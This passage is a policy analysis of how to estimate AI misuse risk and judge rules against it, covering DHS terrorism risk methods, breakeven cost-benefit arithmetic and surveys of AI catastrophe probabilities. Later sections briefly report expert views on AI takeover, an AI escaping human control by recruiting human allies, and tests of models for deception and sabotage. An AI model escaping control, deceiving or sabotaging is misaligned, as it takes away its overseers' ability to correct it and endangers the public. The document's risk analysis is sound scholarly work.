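None of the nine scenarios provides a direct estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. The closest is the attack on a multi-state electricity company, in which about a million customers lose power and losses total billions of dollars. Murray and colleagues did not model the most extreme losses separately, and say that doing so would probably make the estimates more accurate.

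Their method also works poorly for attacks that have never happened. If there were no attackers before AI, no multiplier can raise that number, so an analyst has to guess how many would appear once AI made the attack possible. The same problem applies to a $100 billion attack, since none is on record.

For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, GovAI asked experts directly about a larger outcome, as the critic of the SaferAI model had suggested. The survey covered worms, programs that spread from computer to computer on their own. In the median forecast, a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in losses in 2026 was about three times as likely if the relevant AI capability were widely available. Expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

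Tripling the pre-AI rate of about 7% a year for attacks of that size would give about 21%. This is a rough upper figure because it assumes that every such attack is a worm and that the capability is already widespread. The pre-AI rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 37%, and that uncertainty affects the estimate more than whether the multiplier is two or three. GovAI's sample was small, and its respondents disagreed about which restrictions on releasing models would reduce the risk most.

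## Terrorism risk in US regulation, with a worked example for AI misuse

US agencies were quantifying the risk of rare, deliberate attacks long before AI became a concern. In April 2004, a presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. DHS finished its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006.

### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

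The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes the method. A contractor built an event tree, which maps possible sequences of events from a terrorist's decision to attack through to the casualties. Dozens of experts supplied a probability for each branch, such as the chance that terrorists would pick a certain target or obtain a certain agent. The analysts multiplied the probabilities along each path and combined the results with estimates of the harm. Righetti and SaferAI later used much the same arithmetic for AI.

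DHS asked the National Research Council, which carried out advisory studies for the National Academies, to review the method. In 2008 the council's committee advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected a list of faults.

The main fault was that experts had estimated the probabilities of terrorists' choices the way engineers estimate the chance that a pump will fail. The committee wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". An analyst would start from what terrorists want, what they are capable of and which defences they can see, then work out which attack would suit them best. In one of the three methods the committee proposed for doing this, the government invests in defences, the terrorists respond to what they see, and the government reacts to the attack with its remaining resources.

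DHS had also published only relative risks, scaled by a number it did not disclose. Readers could see that one agent ranked above another but not whether either risk was large. The committee did not expect precise probabilities, but it thought officials needed some sense of the magnitude. Similarly, if readers learn that AI triples the risk of an attack, they still need the pre-AI rate to judge how large the risk is.

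Other faults came from unnecessary detail. Experts had to give a range of probabilities for each branch, although only the average of each range affected the result. The model of how diseases spread needed data that did not exist for any agent on the list. The assessment also calculated the harm from a series of attacks, but the committee objected that every assumption in the model would change after the first real attack.

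Parnell and colleagues, who all sat on the committee, illustrate the main fault with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as its target and airliners as its weapon. Multiplying these probabilities together, and then by the number of deaths, would have made the risk look insignificant. The example is less convincing than the general objection, because any one plot is improbable in advance, and adding up all the plots that experts can imagine would restore much of the overall risk. The more serious problem is that terrorists look for whatever the experts have neglected.

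DHS resisted parts of the review. The technical response that DHS compiled includes a May 2008 letter to the president of the National Academies disputing the recommendation on intelligent adversaries. DHS also complained that some recommendations went well beyond a review of methods. In public, it promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments.

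The committee's objection applies to Righetti's model too, because he enters intent as a fixed rate that he estimated in advance. It applies less to the choice of target, because his result does not depend on which city an attacker picks.

### A breakeven analysis of a border rule

Another part of DHS took a different approach. In the mid-2000s, US Customs and Border Protection planned to make American citizens show a passport or a similar document when they entered by land from Canada or Mexico. The rule's costs were fairly easy to estimate, but nobody knew how many attacks it would prevent. Willis and LaTourrette (2008), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit‐Cost Analysis*, worked out how many it would have to prevent. Their formula is:

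needed risk reduction = yearly cost of the rule ÷ expected annual loss without the rule

They took the expected loss from a commercial model that Risk Management Solutions had built for insurers. It covers dozens of types of attack on several thousand American targets, and experts revise its probabilities twice a year. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in a longer working paper with the same title, report that its standard results average 450 deaths, about 8,350 injuries and $1.3 billion of property losses a year. Most of the injuries are minor, and the main calculation leaves them out. At $3 million per death and $79,000 for each of the roughly 1,230 more serious injuries, the total loss is about $2.7 billion a year. The preferred version of the rule cost $360 million a year, so it had to reduce terrorism losses by 13% to pay for itself.

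Valuing each death at $6 million and using a higher value for severe injuries raised the expected loss to $5.2 billion and lowered the needed risk reduction to 7%. If the true risk was half the model's estimate, the rule would have to remove 14% to 26% of it, and if the risk was double, 3.5% to 6.6%. The model also left out losses that commercial insurers do not normally cover, such as deaths among government workers and bystanders, so these estimates of the needed reduction were probably too high.

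The formula gives no usable answer in some cases. If the rule costs more than the expected loss, it would have to reduce that loss by more than 100% to break even, which is impossible. If the expected loss is zero, the rule is worth having only if it saves money.

LaTourrette and Willis also show a version for a single kind of attack, which divides the rule's cost by the loss from one attack. In the commercial model, a nuclear explosion in an American city causes an average loss of $42 billion. The border rule costs $425 million a year, so it would pay for itself if it prevented one such explosion every 100 years. They consider this version better suited to rules aimed at a specific weapon or target, because a broad rule affects too many kinds of attack to list.

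Neither version predicts how much risk a rule will remove. LaTourrette and Willis suggest evaluating programmes after they begin, running simulations or asking experts, and say all these methods need more research.

### The cyber incident reporting rule

The US government is now finishing a cyberattack reporting rule whose benefits are even harder to count. A March 2022 law requires the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious incidents. Operators will have 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

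The final rule was due in autumn 2025 under the law's timetable, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA missed that date. In July 2026, after a lapse in DHS funding had delayed meetings with industry, it expected to finish in September. It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). The review was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

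Congress set the reporting duty by statute, so it does not depend on any estimate of how likely an attack is, though such an estimate could still inform decisions about which companies must report. A report does not stop the attack it describes, but it helps if CISA can warn other companies before the same attacker reaches them. An analyst therefore has to estimate how often warnings would arrive in time as well as how often attacks happen. Breakeven analysis suits a rule like this because the cost of filing reports is much easier to estimate than the value of a warning.

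Reports could also improve the baselines. Analysts now piece together the cost of large attacks from company accounts, press estimates and criminals' websites. A few years of compulsory reports would give them a better count of attacks on critical infrastructure, but not better loss figures unless companies reported losses too.

### Attackers who respond to defences

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, took the National Research Council's objection further. (Brown had served on the Council's committee.) They argued that a terrorist's choice may have no fixed probability for an analyst to estimate, because it depends on what the terrorist learns, including about the analysis.

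Unlike earthquakes, terrorists can react to forecasts. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and terrorists who know the ranking avoid the top two because they expect strong defences there. Their reaction makes the ranking wrong. If they instead pick whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, any ranking will come true, even one drawn at random.

Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from each to 200,000. An analyst might expect the terrorists to choose B and therefore put all the protection there.

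But suppose the terrorists can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that they find it would, in which case they attack with B, and otherwise they try A. Protecting only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting lightly against both saves 576,000. Depending on what the terrorists can find out, the probability that they choose A is 0%, 30% or 40%, and the defender cannot tell which.

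Past data can mislead for a similar reason. Brown and Cox invent a record of 2,111 attacks by two kinds of attacker:

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is about twice as likely as A to succeed for both kinds of attacker. A appears to succeed four times as often in the bottom row only because elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen defences against A, and if this pushes elite attackers towards B, their success rate will nearly double. Records of AI misuse can mislead in the same way. If skilled criminals mostly use one company's models and beginners another's, the success rates for each company will reflect its users as well as its models.

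In a later reply to critics, Brown and Cox said that trying to fix the problem by asking analysts to consider what terrorists know could be worse than useless when terrorists know things the analysts do not. They recommend listing all the probabilities consistent with the facts and choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst of those cases. They also recommend spending more on systems that keep working after an attack, which helps no matter what the attacker chooses.

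Brown and Cox's examples are about which attack a terrorist will choose. The total number of people who attempt any attack in a year may be steadier than that choice, particularly when an estimate covers millions of potential attackers rather than one organisation. Their argument therefore weakens a yearly rate for all lone attackers less than it weakens a ranking of targets. It considerably weakens any forecast of what an AI rule will achieve, because if a rule tightens the safeguards on commercial models, some attackers will switch to models they can download. The rule's benefit is the reduction in risk that remains after they switch.

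### Whether breakeven analysis avoids the problem

Breakeven analysis for a single kind of attack doesn't need the probability of an attack, as a regulator might reply to Brown and Cox. It uses only the rule's cost and the loss from one attack. But officials must still judge whether the rule would prevent as many attacks as the result requires, such as one nuclear explosion per century, which requires some idea of how often attacks would otherwise happen.

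The version with an expected annual loss includes experts' probabilities. Willis and LaTourrette accounted for the uncertainty by halving and doubling the loss, which changed the needed reduction by a factor of four. The estimates for AI misuse are far less certain. Righetti's 90% interval for yearly deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000.

Breakeven analysis is still useful because it can show that a rule's benefits would cover its costs at every plausible level of risk, in which case officials don't need to settle which level is right. It can also account for attackers who switch methods, because an analyst can define the needed reduction as the fall in total risk after attackers have adapted.

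### An invented rule on AI misuse

Suppose a rule costing $1 billion a year requires developers to test their models for biological misuse and restrict the dangerous ones. The cost should include what legitimate users lose, just as the cost of the border rule included trips that people no longer took. Assume the agency values preventing a death at $13 million. This figure, the value of a statistical life, is based on what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying, which economists often estimate from the extra wages in dangerous jobs.

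At that value, the rule must prevent about 77 deaths a year:

$1 billion ÷ $13 million ≈ 77

In Righetti's scenario, AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, so the rule needs to remove only 0.6% of the added risk to break even. His reviewers' estimates imply about 6,000 extra deaths, which raises the needed reduction to 1.3%. Either figure makes the rule look well worth its cost. If AI gives attackers no help, however, it adds no deaths, and the rule cannot break even.

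Even on Righetti's figures, the needed reduction for a US regulation would be far higher than 0.6%, because the main analysis under Circular A-4 would count only American deaths. If deaths were spread in proportion to population, 480 of the 12,000 would be American, and the needed reduction would rise to 16%.

Some of the remaining risk comes from models the rule can't reach, because people have already downloaded them or foreign developers release them. Suppose these models account for half of the remaining risk. Righetti's scenario also assumes no safeguards, but developers already run filters that would stay in place without the rule. Suppose those filters prevent half of the rest.

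| Deaths counted | Righetti: extra deaths a year | Needed reduction | Reviewers: extra deaths a year | Needed reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, no safeguards | 12,000 | 0.6% | 6,000 | 1.3% |
| United States only | 480 | 16% | 240 | 32% |
| Only from models the rule can reach | 240 | 32% | 120 | 64% |
| Only those that existing safeguards miss | 120 | 64% | 60 | Over 100% |

The two corrections of one half are invented, and a real analysis would need evidence for both. Together they still show that only a small part of a headline estimate may be relevant to a particular rule. With Righetti's figures, the rule would have to remove nearly two-thirds of the risk within its reach for its benefits to cover its costs. With the reviewers' figures, its costs would exceed its benefits even if it worked perfectly.

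Using averages instead of Righetti's medians, however, raises the estimate to roughly 50,000 additional deaths a year from AI. The same three corrections would reduce that to 500, and the rule would need to prevent only 15% of those deaths.

An agency may also report effects abroad separately. Suppose it counted deaths everywhere and used a lower global value of $3 million per death. The rule would then need to prevent 333 deaths a year. The corrections for models and safeguards would leave 3,000 of the original 12,000 deaths, so the rule would need to prevent 11% of those remaining. A country that expects others to adopt similar rules has good reason to consider this figure, because most of the people each country's rule protects live elsewhere.

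The example counts only deaths. The National Research Council committee urged DHS to include economic and agricultural losses, and including them here would lower every needed reduction in the table. LaTourrette and Willis add that values based on workplace accidents may be too low for terrorism, because people tend to regard risks as worse when they are hard to control and could kill thousands at once.

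### When the measured uplift goes in

The figures above assume that AI already helps as much as it does in Righetti's scenario. The AI of mid-2025 probably did not help that much. His model gives a risk multiplier of about 1.1 to 1.4 when it uses the results of the Active Site trial, which would add 200 to 800 deaths a year to his pre-AI median of 2,000. After the three corrections, two to eight American deaths remain, compared with the 77 that the rule must prevent. Using averages raises the range to eight to 32, still below 77.

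The case for the rule therefore depends on what newer models can do, or will be able to do while the rule is in force. Suppose the rule would prevent half of the 500 deaths left in the calculation with averages, or 250 a year, if models reached the level in Righetti's scenario. Ignoring the small benefit if models are below that level, the rule's benefits exceed its costs if the chance that models are at that level is above 77 ÷ 250, or about 31%.

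A regulator can get evidence about that probability from a laboratory trial in months, but would need centuries of historical records to rule out even a 1% yearly risk of an epidemic. The 31% still depends on Righetti's estimates of intent, escalation and deaths, which a trial would not test.

### The same method for a cyber loss

The record from 2009 to 2023 gives a pre-AI rate of about 7% a year for cyberattacks that cost at least $10 billion. The median respondent in GovAI's survey on computer worms expected AI to triple the rate if the relevant capability became widely available. That would add 14 percentage points a year.

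If each attack cost exactly $10 billion, the extra expected loss would be $1.4 billion a year, and a rule costing $1 billion would have to remove 71% of it to break even. But some attacks would cost much more. With an exponent of 1 and a maximum loss of $1 trillion, the average is about $56 billion per attack. The extra expected loss is then about $7.8 billion a year, and the rule would have to remove only 13% of it.

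The corrections are the same as before, except that we use economic output instead of population to estimate the US share of losses, because population is a poor guide to who loses money. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so we assume it bears a quarter of the losses, just under $2 billion. The rule would then have to reduce those losses by 51% to cover its cost. If it can reach only half of the models behind the losses, it can address only $0.98 billion, slightly less than it costs. Allowing for existing safeguards halves that again to $0.49 billion.

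On these inputs, the rule cannot break even by preventing cyber catastrophes alone. It might if it also reduced everyday cybercrime, which costs about $400 billion a year worldwide. If AI raised that cost by a tenth, the same corrections would reduce the $40 billion increase to $2.5 billion, and the rule would need to prevent 40% of that to break even. An agency should report this benefit separately, because justifying a rule as protection against catastrophe would be misleading if most of its value came from preventing ordinary theft.

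### Adding biological and cyber losses

If a single rule reduces both kinds of risk, its cost should be weighed against both reductions. An analyst can add the two expected annual losses, even if the risks are connected, as long as both are averages in the same year's dollars, for the same population and against the same no-rule baseline. Valuing 500 deaths at $13 million each gives $6.5 billion, and adding the cyber loss of $0.49 billion brings the total to about $7 billion. The rule would need to remove 14% of that total to cover its cost.

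Both estimates must also assume the same level of AI. Righetti's scenario describes models that help many more science graduates in the laboratory, while the cyber estimate assumes that models able to help create worms are widely available. If the cyber scenario arrives years before Righetti's, no single year has an expected loss of $7 billion. The analyst must also avoid counting an event twice, such as an attack on hospital computers during a deliberate epidemic.

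Ranges are harder to combine. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that biological misuse costs an average of $100 billion a year and a 90% chance that it costs almost nothing, and believes the same about cyber misuse. The upper end of the 90% credible interval is $100 billion for each. If the two are independent, there is only a 1% chance that both are high, so the upper end for the total is still about $100 billion. Adding the two upper ends would give $200 billion, which is correct if both are high in exactly the same circumstances.

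The expected total is $20 billion in both cases, so any link between the two risks affects the range but not the average. For AI misuse, they are probably linked, because a general improvement in models or a failure of safeguards at a leading developer could help both kinds of attacker. The link is unlikely to be perfect, since biological attacks also require laboratory work.

The practical solution is to simulate both losses together. In each run, the analyst draws a level of AI capability and a strength of safeguards, uses them to draw a biological loss and a cyber loss, and adds the two. The range of totals over many thousands of runs reflects the link between the two losses. The analyst should still publish the separate results, because in this example the biological losses make up 93% of the total and depend mostly on a small chance of an extremely deadly epidemic.

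## Misuse baselines compared with overall probabilities of AI catastrophe

The losses calculated so far come only from deliberate misuse. An overall probability of AI catastrophe, sometimes called p(doom), covers all causes, usually without separating them.

### Where overall probabilities come from

Many estimates of the overall probability of AI catastrophe come from surveys. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, then divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity. Respondents gave "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%.

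Each respondent also answered one of three questions about extinction. The broadest asked for the chance that AI will cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with no deadline. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. Another group estimated the chance of the same outcome happening specifically because humans cannot control AI, and their median was 10%. An outcome cannot be less likely than one of the ways it could happen, so the higher median must be due to chance or the wording of the question.

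In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters worked in teams for months, wrote out their reasons and competed for prizes. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so the institute rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Both groups gave higher figures for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts.

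In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel about a catastrophe of the same size. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert's answer depended on how fast AI advances by 2030. With slow progress, the median forecast was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, it was 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, set a much lower threshold for catastrophe, counting more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. In late 2025, they asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. If governments and companies add no new safeguards, the experts' average probability of catastrophe from 2025 to 2030 was 21% for weapons and cyberattacks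 and about 17% for misalignment. At least 18 of the 24 risks had a probability of 10% or more. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% or higher, but Saeri and colleagues warn against that inference because the risks are probably linked.

Individual experts make the most widely quoted estimates. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and people can no longer stop them. He thinks many people would probably die, but deaths are not part of the definition. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said a week later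 that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He spoke as a private citizen, and put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three unless the industry slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, the two figures imply about a 30% chance of takeover once it exists.

EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives a three-year estimate that assumes AI companies take no proactive steps. A constant 10% annual risk would come to only 27% over three years. The difference makes sense if the risk rises over time, or if the 10% allows for some precautions.

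| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of human power | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Median 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Median 12% |
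| AI experts, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| AI experts, late 2025 | Misalignment kills over a million people, costs over $100 billion or does comparable damage | 2025–2030 | Mean about 17% |
| Paul Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |

### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates vary partly because they measure different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), with Christiano at 46%. His recent 10% doesn't show that he has become more optimistic. The 46% was his 2023 estimate that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI. The 10% is for an AI takeover in a single year, and is nearly half his 2023 figure of 22% for a takeover. Even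 one person's figures for similar outcomes can vary widely. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion as putting the existential threat above 50%.

The choice of respondents matters at least as much. When the audience at a public event at Harvard answered a question adapted from the 2023 researcher survey, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in wording and the years between the surveys. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the same survey question. Their answers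 are a poor check on the human ones because the models learned from text that includes human opinions about AI risk.

Forecasters' track records have not yet helped people choose among them. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred on four benchmarks, and experts had given 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about the long term than the others.

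### Narayanan and Kapoor's critique

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters cannot justify any of these numbers to a sceptic. Insurers can justify the price of a car policy by counting accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to count. Astronomers can estimate asteroid risk by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and using physics to work out how big an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI, where the outcome depends on technical progress and politics. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which varied widely even among people who had spent months in the 2022 tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it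 close to zero.

They also explain why a good record on other questions cannot settle the matter. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. When the true chance is one in a million, that forecaster overstates it by a factor of 10,000. On a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the accurate forecaster would score better.

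Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI catastrophe probably overstate the risk. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and worried people are more likely to forecast AI risk. The scoring rule also penalizes forecasters far more for calling a rare event impossible than for overstating its chance. The danger for policy is that multiplying even a 1% probability by billions of deaths can justify almost any restriction.

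One reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They answer a similar point in a footnote by putting the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable rule for legislators, but it is not evidence that the risk is low.

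### The assumptions behind the misuse route

Analysts of misuse hope to avoid this critique by starting from events that have happened. They have to assume that past attack rates are a guide to future ones, but attackers adapt to defences, as Brown and Cox argued, and AI may change who attacks. The usual reply is that the record only has to describe the world without AI, because the risk multiplier accounts for what AI changes. This works reasonably well for cyberattacks, which have a record of large losses. For epidemics, 50 years without a terrorist one give only an upper bound of about 6% a year. That is still a tighter bound than the record gives for a takeover. Even if a takeover had been possible throughout the past three years, its absence would, by the same standard, rule out only yearly risks above 63%.

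Estimating misuse risk from a baseline also requires measuring uplift. The Active Site trial was too small to rule out a doubling of beginners' success, and its models were out of date by the time the results appeared. Yet some forecasters lowered their risk estimates after seeing those results, whereas four months of argument without such new evidence had changed estimates little in the 2022 tournament. Researchers also test models for deception and sabotage, which bears on misalignment, but analysts can't use those results as a multiplier because there is no known rate to multiply.

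The weakest assumption is that uplift in a trial carries over to real attackers. Paid volunteers in a supplied laboratory don't have to evade police and aren't motivated by a grievance. AI might also persuade more people to attempt an attack, which no trial can measure. Neither Righetti's model nor the forecasters' answers test what an attacker would do, though analysts can point out in the assumption's defense that both turn the Active Site result into similar multipliers. The assumption is easier to defend for cyberattacks, because AI agents can do much of the work themselves and developers can see some real attacks as they happen.

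Finally, analysts have to separate misuse from misalignment. The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues gave 21.5% to "dangerous capabilities" and 21% to weapons and cyberattacks, but an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in both categories. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a harder case that Christiano raised in Toronto. He warned that an AI system trying to escape human control could recruit human allies, and that the public might not know whether to blame the AI, a government or a company. Sorting events by whether a person intended the harm settles most cases, including every large attack in the historical record. It would fail if investigators could not find out who had started an attack, and the misuse and misalignment rates would then both be wrong.

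### How much of the critique applies to misuse estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about extinction, but some of it applies here too. Analysts have no past terrorist epidemics to count either, and Righetti's figures for intent and escalation are judgements. The comparisons he considered when estimating intent differ by a factor of about 5,000. A good track record also cannot show whether a forecaster is right to put the yearly risk at 0.3% rather than 0.03%.

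Ranges for misuse risk are not reliably narrower than those for overall risk. If cyberattacks costing at least $10 billion had a pre-AI rate of 7% a year, attacks costing $100 billion are ten times rarer, and AI triples the rate, the chance of at least one $100 billion attack in five years is about 10%. Across the 95% interval for the pre-AI rate, that chance ranges from 0.3% to 43%, which includes the 21% that Saeri's experts gave for a broader set of attacks.

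A better argument for the misuse route is that other people can find its mistakes. Anyone who redoes Righetti's arithmetic on assassination plots, for example, will find the thirtyfold discrepancy. Few overall probabilities allow this, though some do. Hadshar quotes an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who multiplied four probabilities:

- 65% that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan strategically
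- 80% that there are strong incentives to build and use them
- 40% that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive
- 65% that some of the unsafe ones seek power in ways that do, for example, over $1 trillion of damage

Multiplying the inputs gives a risk of about 14% by 2070. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, ran a similar calculation with wide ranges for the inputs. His best estimate was about 1.6%, and he thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3%. Anyone can inspect both calculations, but every input is a judgement, so critics can dispute the numbers without being able to correct them.

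| | Misuse baseline | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that people have counted or tested | Past attacks, losses and trial results, but not intent or escalation | Almost none |
| Steps that others can rerun | Most of them | Few, apart from step-by-step estimates such as Carlsmith's |
| Predictions that people can check soon | Repeat trials and yearly cybercrime losses | AI capabilities, but rarely the catastrophe itself |
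| Width of range | 0.15% to 13% a year for Righetti's epidemic with AI | 0.25% to 12% by 2100 for the middle half of AI experts in 2022 |
| Harms covered | Intended attacks of the kinds in the model | All harms from AI |

The two ranges in the table measure different things. Righetti's is one analyst's uncertainty, while the other shows how far experts disagree.

Some predictions relevant to misuse can soon be checked. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. The 2026 panel's median expert expected $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Earlier predictions about AI's abilities have tended to be too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in SaferAI's cyber model. In the Forecasting Research Institute's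 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. A model reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed.

By contrast, a year without a takeover would do little to test Christiano's estimate. Someone who began the year thinking that a takeover risk of 10% and one of 1% were equally likely to be right would end it favouring 1% by only 52 to 48.

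### What American courts ask of uncertain estimates

US courts expect agencies to make a finding about a risk and explain it, even when they cannot know the risk exactly. In its 1980 benzene decision, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that cut workers' permitted exposure from ten parts per million to one, because the safety agency had not shown that the existing limit left a significant risk. The main opinion said this requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket". It said a one-in-a-billion chance of death would clearly not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. The agency could also make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

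Righetti's estimate of 14,000 expected deaths a year with AI comes to about one death per 13,000 people over a 45-year working life, which falls between the Court's two examples. The decision interpreted a workplace safety law, so a rule on AI would have to meet the standard in its own statute.

In 1983 the Court overturned the withdrawal of a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had not adequately explained its decision. Agencies must show a rational connection between the facts they find and the choice they make. The same year, the Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would not leak, because the Commission had openly considered the uncertainty. It said judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. The Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended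 deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes but kept deferential review of their factual findings.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on a waste store at California's Diablo Canyon power plant, partly because it could not quantify the risk. In 2006, a federal appeals court held that this reason was inadequate because the Commission could assess the risk in other ways. Another appeals court declined to follow that decision in 2009, in a case about a New Jersey plant.

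Under these standards, an agency that only reported the median of a survey would have trouble explaining how it got from the evidence to its rule. Showing that people find the risk unacceptable would not be enough either. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate in pursuit of American leadership in AI, but their answers do not establish how large the risk is. A misuse baseline gives judges facts and reasoning to review. It also gives the rule's opponents more to attack, because they can rerun the calculation. An unexplained discrepancy like the one in Righetti's intent figures could seriously damage an agency's case.

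### What a misuse figure leaves out

The experts in Saeri's study rated misalignment nearly as dangerous as weapons and cyberattacks. If governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions, the probabilities fall to 9% for misalignment and 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. An official who treated a misuse estimate as the overall risk would miss a danger the experts considered about three-quarters as likely. Adding the two figures would not give the total risk, since some catastrophes could fall into both categories.

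Misuse baselines also leave out accidents. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel estimated the chance that, by 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure as causes. They mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often, in the same tier as transport accidents.

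A misuse baseline can also miss kinds of attack that nobody has attempted, since an attack-chain model covers only the routes its builders imagined. Suppose a model puts the yearly risk at 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that it omits something and the true risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about 0.06%, six times the model's estimate, and most of it comes from the possibility of error. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, so the 5% would have to be a guess, like the probabilities they criticise.

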